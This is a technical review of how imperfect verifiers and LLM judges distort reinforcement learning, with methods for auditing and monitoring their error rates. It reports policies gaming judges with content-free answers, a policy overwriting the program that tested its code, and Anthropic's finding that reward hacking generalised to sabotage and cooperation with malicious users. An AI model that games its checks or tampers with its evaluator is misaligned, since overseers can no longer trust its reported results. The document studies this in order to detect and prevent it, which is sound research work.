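Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. One trigger appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts those answers 60% of the time, so the trigger's exposure is about 3.1 accepted answers per step. Another trigger appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.2. The policy would probably exploit the first trigger sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

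Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seven judges and 14 kinds of answer with no content. The policy exploited at least one of these patterns in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited had the highest FPR in only 6 of those 12 runs, and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In six further runs with two patterns each, the policy again always exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

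The measure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the further runs, the second pattern later replaced the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Only a pattern the judge accepts more often can then earn a positive average advantage.

These experiments also do not show how a policy comes across an error unaided, because Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned it to produce the patterns. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, 19 matched any of them. In control runs without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited no errors in 300 steps, or 76,800 answers. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per batch, so if each training step used one batch, their policy had generated about 3.7 million answers by step 450. A short trial run can therefore miss an error that the policy will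 exploit in a full run.

Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the off-the-shelf one. They suggested that the policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf judge. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both judges on hard problems. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf judge in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the off-the-shelf judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. The difference between the judges may therefore be enough to explain Huang and colleagues' result.

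**Scarce good answers.** Lyu and colleagues also compared hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on the easy problems in none. On hard problems, an accepted bad answer was more often the only rewarded answer in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

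Helff and colleagues saw a related pattern when they tested existing models on their logic tasks. The models gave 40 shortcut answers on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. These tests don't show how the models learned to take shortcuts, but the results are consistent with the idea that models take more of them when legitimate solutions are hard to find.

**Association with good answers.** Wang and colleagues measured how long a policy took to exploit a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer. They counted exploitation as starting once the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers, so the policy would have received its first bonuses before then.

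The table gives the onset for each feature. The number in brackets is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Rewarded feature | Medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Step 68 (1.02) | Never |
| Specific words | Step 91 (0.91) | Step 116 (1.09) |
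| Fixed format | Never | Step 301 (0.86) |
| Self-praise | Step 460 (0.57) | Step 478 (0.53) |

Within each subject, features that were more strongly associated with good answers took hold sooner. This fits the role of conditional advantage described earlier. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the order holds only approximately when the two subjects are combined.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited the other two biases because the features were too rare in those subjects. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could usually produce the features, writing blessing phrases in 98.67% of trials, self-praise in 95% and the fixed format in 66%. A developer therefore needs to measure both whether the policy can produce a trigger and how often it does so unprompted.

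Self-praise took the longest to appear, and a developer who monitored only the first 400 steps would have missed it. Yet it did the most damage on the benchmarks closest to the training tasks. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this bias scored 36.1%, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% when trained without any added bias.

Evidence on the model family is more limited. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that tested its code. It learned to do so in only two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone. Chance also matters. In another study they cite, training against a fallible judge collapsed in five of ten runs with different random seeds.

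Helff and colleagues tested existing models and found large differences even within a family. GPT-5-nano gave 368 shortcut answers on 1,000 tasks, while GPT-5 gave 4. Olmo-3-32B gave none, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, gave 13. The researchers conclude that only models trained with RLVR give shortcut answers, since none of the others did. However, three of the eight RLVR configurations they list also gave none, and they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The differences could come from size, initial behaviour or training as much as from the family.

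### Effects beyond the task

Rewarding a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a right one if the policy learns to cheat and then cheats on other tasks too.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined this risk in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

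Ordinary false positives may not have this effect. In one variation, where the training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to use them but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the harm depends on whether the model treats its behaviour as cheating, not only on whether a wrong answer earns a reward. A program that fails on an untested input may be an honest attempt with a bug, and rewarding it can reinforce the bug without teaching the model to deceive.

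The errors in this section fall between accidental bugs and deliberate tampering. An overlong medical answer that meets its rubric doesn't look like cheating, but an empty answer written to satisfy a judge comes closer. Helff and colleagues found some logic answers that disguised a list of trains as a general rule, which they regard as especially worrying. The four training studies measured answer quality, not whether the policies became more deceptive elsewhere, so they can't show where exploiting an error becomes deliberate tampering.

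The Anthropic result also depends on a model that already knew about the exploits, so it does not show how often a policy would develop the same behavior without that knowledge. Even so, it is a reason to give false positives that reward cheating more weight than they get in J, which weighs the two error rates equally.

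## Estimating error rates before training

An audit before training can show how often the verifier errs on the policy's initial answers, in which direction, and on which kinds of task, but it can't find every error that the policy will later exploit. The answers should come from the policy itself, because a verifier's error rates can change with the model that writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without an answer key whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

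### Sampling and labelling

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the starting policy on the training tasks, using the prompt, temperature and length limit planned for training.
2. Run the verifier on every answer, with its training settings, and record the share it accepts.
3. Draw one random sample from the accepted answers and another from the rejected ones. Have a better judge, ideally a person with a worked solution, label each answer without seeing the verdict.
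4. Weight the results from each sample by the share of all answers that the verifier accepted or rejected.

Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of answers, and the labels show that 5% of the accepted answers are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are right. For every 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Verifier rejects | 70 | 630 | 700 |
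| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

The FPR is 15/645, or about 2.3%, the FNR is 70/355, or about 20%, and J is about 0.78. Using the unweighted rates instead would be misleading, because the 5% error rate among accepted responses is about twice the FPR and the 10% error rate among rejected responses is about half the FNR.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately matters most on hard tasks. If the verifier accepts only 3% of answers, a random sample of 400 answers to label would include about 12 accepted ones, too few to estimate how many accepted answers are wrong.

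Even a few mistakes by the better judge can distort the result. Suppose it marks 3% of right answers as wrong and makes no other errors. In the example, it would mark 7.9% of accepted answers as wrong instead of the correct 5%, and the estimated FPR would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. A second person should therefore recheck the answers on which the judge and the verifier disagree, along with some of those on which they agree.

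### How many labels an audit needs

In the example, 200 labels for accepted answers and 200 for rejected ones give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.3% to 4.1% for the FPR and 14% to 27% for the FNR. The precision of the FPR estimate depends mostly on the number of accepted answers labeled, and the precision of the FNR estimate depends mostly on the number of rejected answers labeled. A developer who worries mainly about false positives should therefore label more accepted answers.

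These intervals assume that the labelled answers are independent, but several answers to the same task are not. If the 2,821 records in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* were independent, they would give a margin of about 2 points. Zhang resampled whole tasks and got a margin of about 12 points, the same as about 66 independent records would give. One answer from each of 400 tasks therefore usually gives a narrower interval than eight answers from each of 50 tasks.

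If the verifier accepts none of 300 independent wrong answers, the FPR is probably below 1%. If the FPR were 1%, the chance of no acceptances would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, if the verifier accepts none of n independent wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is about 3/n.

A bound on the average error rate does not rule out an exploitable error. If one wrong answer in 1,000 triggers such an error, a sample of 300 wrong answers will include no examples of it 74% of the time. A training run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step would produce about 100 of these answers, even if training never made them more common.

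Estimating J to within a given percentage takes more labels when J is small. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the number needed grows at most in proportion to 1/J², so cutting J from 0.8 to 0.2 could multiply it by 16. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, which gave 747 right answers and 747 altered ones. For this sample, their theorem guarantees an error in J of at most 0.108 with 95% confidence, which is 18% and 23.5% of the estimated J for their two mathematics reward models. This bound is conservative, since an ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.04 for each model.

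### Splitting the rates by difficulty and type

A verifier's overall error rates can be low even when it often fails on the tasks where the policy has most to learn. Suppose the policy writes 500 answers to easy tasks, 80% of them right, and 500 to hard tasks, 5% of them right. The verifier rejects 2% of the right answers on easy tasks and half of those on hard tasks. On average, it rejects 20.5 of the 425 right answers, so the overall FNR is only 4.8%.

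The overall FNR mostly reflects easy tasks, because most right answers come from them, while the overall FPR is weighted towards hard tasks, which produce most of the wrong answers. Difficulty can also affect a judge's accuracy directly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

A verifier's error rate can depend as much on the type of task or answer as on difficulty. Xin's checker, for example, accepted off-by-one answers only for large numbers. Useful ways to split error rates for mathematics include by the form of the answer and the source of the problem. For code, they might include by the number of tests and the kind of program.

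If a developer groups tasks by how often the verifier accepts the policy's answers, the low-acceptance group will include both tasks the policy cannot solve and tasks the verifier cannot grade correctly. The developer can tell these apart only by labelling answers from that group as correct or incorrect.

Each group needs enough of its own labels, so five groups with 400 labels each would need 2,000 in total. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all tasks and left estimating separate rates by difficulty to future work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that includes the judge's true and false positive rates and can allow them to vary between groups of answers.

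### Correcting an observed pass rate

Once a developer knows the FPR and J, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true pass rate from the share of answers the verifier accepts:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − FPR) / J

In the example, (0.30 − 0.023)/0.78 gives 35.5%, the true share in the table. The correction is useful for answers that nobody has labelled. If the verifier accepts 45% of a new batch and its error rates have not changed, the true pass rate is about 55%.

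The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + FNR), because false positives then outnumber false negatives, and too low when the true rate is above that threshold. The threshold is about 11% in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, which gives a threshold of 75%.

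The correction becomes unreliable as J approaches 0. A one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.3 points when J is 0.78, and by 20 points when J is 0.05. When J is exactly 0, the verifier accepts the same share of answers whatever the true pass rate, so the true rate can't be estimated from the observed one. The corrected rate can also fall below 0 or above 1.

With a weak verifier, it may be better to use the human labels to measure the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction estimates the pass rate more precisely than the same number of human labels used alone. For a policy that is right half the time and a judge with equal error rates, J must be at least about 0.71, so both error rates must be below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot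 responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

That comparison covers a single estimate. In training, the same labels can be reused across several checkpoints if the verifier's error rates remain stable, which favours the correction. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind such corrections may hold better for one model than for another. The difference between two corrected scores may then partly reflect a change in the verifier's error rates.

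### Tests with known answers

Some tests need no labelling because their builders already know which answers are right. Xin's rewrites of reference answers test a verifier's recall this way, but only for the kinds of rewriting they include.

Running a verifier on deliberately broken solutions measures its FPR in the same way. El Mansouri and colleagues changed numbers in mathematical answers and added bugs to programs. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B had an FPR of 53% on the broken programs and rejected 23.3% of the correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.24.

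An estimated FPR depends heavily on which wrong solutions are used to measure it. Suppose a test suite catches every program that crashes but accepts 40% of programs that fail only on an empty list. A sample of only crashing programs would give an FPR of 0%, and a sample of only empty-list bugs would give 40%. If 80% of the initial policy's wrong programs crash and the other 20% have the empty-list bug, the FPR during its first updates is 8%.

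Mistakes designed to fool the verifier, like those of Rajan's attacker, show what the verifier could accept, not what it usually accepts. To estimate the starting FPR, a developer can label a sample of the policy's wrong answers, sort them by type of mistake, and weight the verifier's acceptance rate for each type by how often the policy makes it. The test should also include mistakes that the policy rarely makes but the verifier often accepts, because training may make them more common.

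### Agreement among several verifiers

Researchers can learn something about verifiers' error rates without labels by having several verifiers mark the same answers. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It treats the correctness of each answer as unknown and assumes that the verifiers err independently of one another among right answers and among wrong answers.

The calculation starts with a guess about which answers are right, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each verifier's FPR and FNR against that guess. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to reliable verifiers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

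Agreement carries this information because, under the independence assumption, the covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is

p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where p is the share of answers that are right. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the covariance is 0.16 for verifiers A and B but 0.08 for A and C and for B and C. C's J must then be half as large as the others', which works out at 0.4 compared with 0.8.

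The method gives wrong estimates if the verifiers make the same mistakes. For example, three copies of the same judge would always agree, so the model would estimate their error rates as zero.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated real judges' errors are. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges therefore provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones, using the earlier formula for the effective sample size of rollout groups, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). The equivalent number of independent judges was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other language inference datasets and a test of preferences between responses.

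Even on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, the human majority disagreed with them 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of those items. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different model families.

The Dawid–Skene model did not solve the problem. Its labels matched the human majority on 70.7% of items in the main set, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On the set where it helped most, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. The best single judge reached 91.2% on that set, but finding the best judge requires labels.

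Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. None of the four tests covered marking mathematics against an answer key, where correlations could differ.

Other panels show similar dependence. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit even a very large panel to between 1.4 and 2 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore be useful for labeling answers even when its agreement is a poor basis for estimating error rates.

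A rule-based checker and a language model may share fewer mistakes than two language models do, because unusual notation causes many of the checker's errors but fewer of the model's. This is a reason to combine different kinds of verifier, but testing whether their errors are independent still requires a small set of human labels.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct a large number of verifier verdicts. The estimated true pass rate is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, plus the average difference (label minus verdict) in the labelled sample. For example, if the verifier accepts 30% of 100,000 answers, and in a random labelled sample of 400 the share of correct answers is 5.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted, the estimate is 35.5%.

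The method gains precision because labels and verdicts usually agree, so their difference varies less than the labels do. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the 400 labels alone and 3.3 for the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same labels.

The same approach can estimate the verifier's error rates. A stronger judge marks every answer, and people label a random subset. Prediction-powered inference then estimates the share of all answers that are wrong and the share that are both wrong and accepted by the verifier. Dividing the second share by the first gives the false positive rate (FPR).

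Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth, each label used with the method is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the running example ρ is 0.81, so each label is worth at most about three. The same ρ is also the ratio of noisy to clean learning speed in GRPO with random errors.

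The main result is that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the method can at best halve the number of labels needed. In experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the method saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The halving limit often won't apply at the start of RLVR. In the example, the policy is right 35.5% of the time, while the verifier's verdicts are correct 91.5% of the time. Checking an answer against a reference is also easier than producing one. The limit matters more when the policy is nearly always right or the judge has to solve the problem itself. The limit also assumes that the labelled answers are a uniform random sample, and Dorner and colleagues note that sampling by group might do somewhat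 better.

High agreement with the truth does not by itself make a judge useful. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of answers at random. The judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time and its average score matches the policy's true accuracy, but its J is 0 and using it does not reduce the number of labels needed.

Prediction-powered inference also needs fresh labels when the policy changes, because its simple form relies on a stable average difference between labels and verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies only on stable error rates. Suppose the policy in the example improves until 70% of its answers are right, while the verifier's error rates stay the same. The verifier would accept about 57% of the answers. Adding the old difference of 5.5 points gives 62%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 70%. Lee and colleagues found the same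 pattern in simulations.

### How well accuracy predicts training results

Verifier benchmarks such as VerifyBench score verifiers on fixed sets of answers. Evidence is mixed on whether these scores predict training results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

This suggests that accuracy can separate poor judges from good ones, and that the poor judges' errors were not random. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level would slow learning without reversing it. But Gupta and Joshi don't give the balance of the test set, and on an unbalanced set the same accuracy could mean a much lower J.

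Among better verifiers, differences in accuracy seem to matter less. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers with a reference, was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In the same study, policies learned to box their answers to suit Math-Verify, which may have removed many of its false negatives and left xVerify with little advantage.

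Ranking verifiers by accuracy can even put them in the wrong order, as it did with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than specialised reward models, although those models scored higher on a standard benchmark. Another model, which scores reasoning steps, withstood attacks designed to fool it but failed when a policy was trained against it.

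Auditing the policy's own answers, as Zhang did, is more informative than an accuracy score, which does not show whether the policy can produce or avoid the errors. Zhang's audit predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, but not how much harm those rewards would do.

### Rare false positives and repeated sampling

The harm from a low false positive rate depends on how many answers the verifier checks. This is clearest in resampling, where a model keeps writing answers until the verifier accepts one. According to the summary in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed that false positives limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power it uses.

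If errors are random, the ceiling on a given task equals the verifier's precision on that task. Extra attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. The table shows how often resampling returns a right answer to a task that the model solves 1% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier | Lenient verifier (FPR 2%, recall 95%) | Strict verifier (FPR 0.1%, recall 50%) |
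|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 32.4% | 83.3% |

The lenient verifier has a J of 0.93 and the strict one a J of 0.50. The lenient one is better with ten attempts but much worse with 1,000, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

*ROC-n-reroll* (2025), by Dorner and colleagues, treats this problem more generally. When a verifier scores answers, raising the cut-off for acceptance lowers its FPR but also its recall, and its ROC curve plots recall against FPR at every cut-off. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), the work shows how this curve governs the trade-off between accuracy and computing power. Gupta and Joshi add that the part of the curve near zero false positives sets the highest accuracy that resampling can reach, and that measurements with few attempts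 can't predict that maximum.

For a task with a given solve rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the FPR to recall. Raising the cut-off increases precision as long as it removes a larger share of the accepted wrong answers than of the accepted right ones. If some wrong answers score as highly as the best right ones, the ratio stops falling and precision levels off below 100%.

Unlike resampling, training changes the policy, so the ceiling does not directly limit what the policy can learn. But larger groups give rare false positives more chances to affect the update. On a task the policy never solves, a verifier with an FPR of 1% accepts at least one wrong answer in about 8% of groups of 8 and 47% of groups of 64. With a perfect verifier, none of those groups would change the policy.

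An FPR below 1% may therefore not be low enough for hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time and recall is 95%, the FPR must be below about 0.11% for 90% of accepted answers to be right. Confirming that with the 3/n rule would take about 2,800 wrong answers, all rejected by the verifier. Running the verifier on 10,000 answers to such tasks and labeling only the ones it accepts would take fewer labels, about 290 for the lenient verifier in the table.

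## Tracking verifier errors while the policy trains

An audit before training tests the verifier on answers that the policy may soon stop producing, so the measured error rates can go out of date even if the verifier stays the same.

### Why the starting rates go out of date

The FPR is an average over the policy's wrong answers, so it depends on which mistakes the policy makes. Suppose the verifier always rejects 98% of the policy's wrong answers and always accepts the other 2%. If training makes the rejected mistakes ten times rarer and leaves the accepted ones as common as before, the FPR rises from 2% to 17%, even though the policy has not learned to exploit the verifier.

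As the first section showed, precision rises as the policy improves, even at a fixed FPR. That section's verifier has 84% precision when 10% of answers are right and 98% when half are. If precision is still 84% when half the answers are right, and recall has not changed, the FPR must have risen from 2% to 18%. The FPR can therefore rise ninefold without any change in precision if the policy is improving.

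The clearest measurement of such a shift comes from a study done outside training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. The rise in FPR mentioned in the previous section comes from this study. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematical answers, its FPR was 32% on those by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Since recall cannot exceed 1, the judge's J on the stronger model's answers was at most 0.17.

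The comparison covered only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the verifier probably didn't accept the stronger model's errors just because they came from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a wrong solution that reads well.

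The judges' false negative rate depended more on problem difficulty, so it could rise as a policy solves harder problems. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems 39.1% of their false negatives involved a mistake in their own solution.

These results compare different models, not checkpoints of one training run, and a verifier with an answer key doesn't need to follow the reasoning. Evidence from training itself is mixed, so a developer can't assume either that error rates will drift or that they will stay constant. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives hardly changed, but Mahmoud and colleagues' weak rubric judge wrongly credited a growing share of new criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a step-scoring model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

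### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that the data training already produces, such as rewards, answers, probabilities and gradients, can't alone guarantee detection of errors that the verifier accepts. Using this data would still be the easiest way to look for drift.

Suppose a test suite doesn't include an empty list, and some of the programs that pass would crash on one. Those programs are wrong if the task allows empty lists and right if it doesn't. The suite gives the same rewards in both cases, and training uses only the rewards, so with the same random choices, the two runs would produce the same programs and the same updates at every step. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

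Proposition 4.1 generalizes this. A monitor that uses only the training record is just as likely to raise an alarm when there are no accepted errors as when there are. A longer record does not help, because the runs with and without accepted errors never diverge.

Proposition 4.2 concerns a monitor that has to identify which accepted answers are wrong, given that some are. If a labelling marks some accepted answers right and others wrong, reversing every label produces another labelling with both kinds of answer. Both labellings fit the verifier's verdicts. Any prediction the monitor makes about an answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its chance of error is at least 50% under one of them.

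Proposition 4.3 uses the same reversal to show that no method using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without any loss of right answers. An update that makes accepted errors rarer under one labelling makes right answers rarer under the other. A KL penalty, which is one such method, can limit how far the share of accepted errors moves from its starting value, but not whether it rises or falls.

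The proofs assume that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed, that the verifier accepts every right answer, and that the monitor has no prior knowledge of which accepted answers are right. The assumption that the verifier accepts every right answer can be dropped because, as Moya and colleagues point out, allowing false negatives only adds possibilities, and the indistinguishable cases remain.

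The lack of prior knowledge matters much more. Anyone who reads the programming task can check whether it allows empty lists, which leaves only one of the two cases. The propositions rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but a monitor may still work on some tasks.

Warning signs of verifier errors work because they draw on knowledge of the task or of how policies learn. A monitor can flag empty answers because an empty answer can't solve a mathematics problem. Flagging a sudden jump in reward, like the one Huang and colleagues saw after about step 450, depends on the assumption that real skill grows gradually. That assumption can fail, because reward may also jump when a policy learns to box its answers. These signs are most useful for choosing which answers to label.

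### What to track

The most direct measure is the oracle reward on a few hundred held-out tasks with carefully checked reference answers. At each checkpoint, the developer grades the policy's answers with both the best available judge and the training verifier. With 500 tasks and one answer per task, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points when half the answers are right, so a slow decline in oracle reward may take several checkpoints to detect.

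The difference between the two average rewards is easy to misread:

verifier reward − oracle reward = share of false positives − share of false negatives

In the previous section's example, the verifier accepted 30% of all answers, and 35.5% of all answers were right. The difference of −5.5 percentage points came from false positives, which made up 1.5% of all answers, and false negatives, which made up 7.0%. If the difference later shrinks to zero, the verifier may be rejecting fewer right answers or accepting more wrong ones, so the developer should count the two errors separately.

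Held-out tasks can't reveal errors caused by flaws in particular training tasks, such as a weak test suite. Finding those errors requires labeling answers to the training tasks, ideally including a separate sample from tasks where the verifier has only recently begun to accept answers. A new exploit is likely to appear in that sample first, while a sample of all accepted answers may come mostly from tasks the policy solved long ago.

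Measuring precision separately for each task type helps for the same reason. Suppose one type supplies 10% of accepted answers and its precision falls from 95% to 45%. If the other types stay at 95%, overall precision falls only to 90%.

Some signs of verifier error can be found without labels at first. A program can periodically count opening phrases, answer lengths and formats, and list those that have become more common as reward has risen. Gupta and Joshi cite a run against a language model judge in which 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:", which a simple count would have revealed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues suggest testing whether superficial features of an answer strongly predict the verifier's verdict.

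A phrase can also spread along with correct work, as "Certainly" did in Egashira and colleagues' runs. To tell whether a phrase is getting wrong answers accepted, a developer has to label some of the answers that contain it.

A second verifier can help find more answers to label. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the answers that verifiers disagreed about were mostly wrong. But disagreement can't reveal wrong answers that both verifiers accept, and the argument behind Proposition 4.1 applies to those errors too.

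A stronger judge is not always much better at catching wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models writing the answers got stronger. A second verifier is more useful if it has information the first one lacks, such as an answer key or additional tests.

Checks must be frequent because some errors spread quickly. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, most of the runs that collapsed settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Checks every 25 steps would have provided two samples by then in the first case and six in the second.

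Monitoring should also continue after a warning sign fades. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated in 99.9% of cases and solved 1.2% of tasks.

### How many accepted answers to label

Suppose the verifier's precision starts at 95% and the developer wants to notice if it falls to 85%. At each check, someone labels a random sample of new answers that the verifier accepted, one per task, and an alarm goes off if too many are wrong. The table gives the exact binomial probabilities.

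| Accepted answers labelled | Alarm if at least this many are wrong | Chance of a false alarm at 95% precision | Chance of an alarm at 85% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 3.4% | 53% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 90% |
| 200 | 19 | 0.6% | 99% |

About 100 labels per check is a reasonable choice. In a run of 500 steps with a check every 25 steps, this requires 2,000 labels and gives a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. With 50 labels per check, the chance would be 54%. Labelling a second sample after each alarm removes most false alarms and requires little extra labelling.

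These figures apply when the developer already knows the starting precision. If the developer estimates it from a sample of the same size as the later ones, each sample needs about 230 answers for a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection. A large sample makes sense for the first measurement because every later check depends on it.

One sample of 100 labels is also too small to reliably detect a drop in a single task group's precision. In the example where one group's precision fell to 45% and overall precision fell to 90%, the alarm would go off only 42% of the time, so each group needs its own 100 labels.

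An alarm does not necessarily mean that the policy is getting worse. Correct answers can become more common while precision falls, provided that the share of answers the verifier accepts rises fast enough. In this example, that share would have to rise from 40% to more than about 44.7%.

The fall in the verifier's precision from 95% to 85% means that it now accepts more than three times as many wrong answers for every right one. If the policy's true pass rate and the verifier's recall have not changed, the false positive rate has also more than tripled.

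### Rechecking rejected answers

Precision samples contain no false negatives, so estimating the FNR requires a look at rejected answers. Cai and colleagues do this during training, with a rule-based checker as the main verifier. At each update, they send every rejected answer to a second verifier with a probability of 10%. The second verifier is TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained to recheck rejections. Dividing the number of rejections it overturns by 0.1 gives an estimate of all the false negatives in the batch, and then

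estimated FNR = estimated false negatives / (estimated false negatives + accepted answers)

Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,024 answers and reject 624. TinyV rechecks about 62 of the rejected answers, or a tenth, and overturns 10. That implies 100 false negatives among all the rejected answers, so the estimated FNR is 100/500, or 20%. This calculation uses the formula in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text has a different denominator, which would give an impossible rate of about 10 (1,000%) for any batch in which TinyV overturned a rejection.

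A single batch gives a rough estimate. In the example, choosing a different random 10% of rejections would typically move it by about 5 points. Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate by adding 10% of each new value to 90% of the running average, which cuts this variation to about 1 point. But the average then takes about 7 updates to reflect half of a sudden change and about 22 to reflect 90%.

The method takes little compute. In each of two runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked about 8,000 answers, or 8% to 9% of all rollouts. It overturned 23% of the rejections it rechecked in one run and 27% in the other. If the runs rechecked 10% of rejections, as described, these figures imply average FNRs of about 49% and 78%, well above the 5% to 22% that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers on mathematics. The checker in these runs may have been unusually strict, or TinyV may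 have overturned many correct rejections.

As in an audit before training, mistakes by the second verifier distort the estimate. Of the 624 rejected answers in the example, 524 are wrong and 100 are correct. If TinyV accepted all the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the estimated FNR would be about 28% instead of 20%. A developer can check for this by having a person label some of the overturned rejections.

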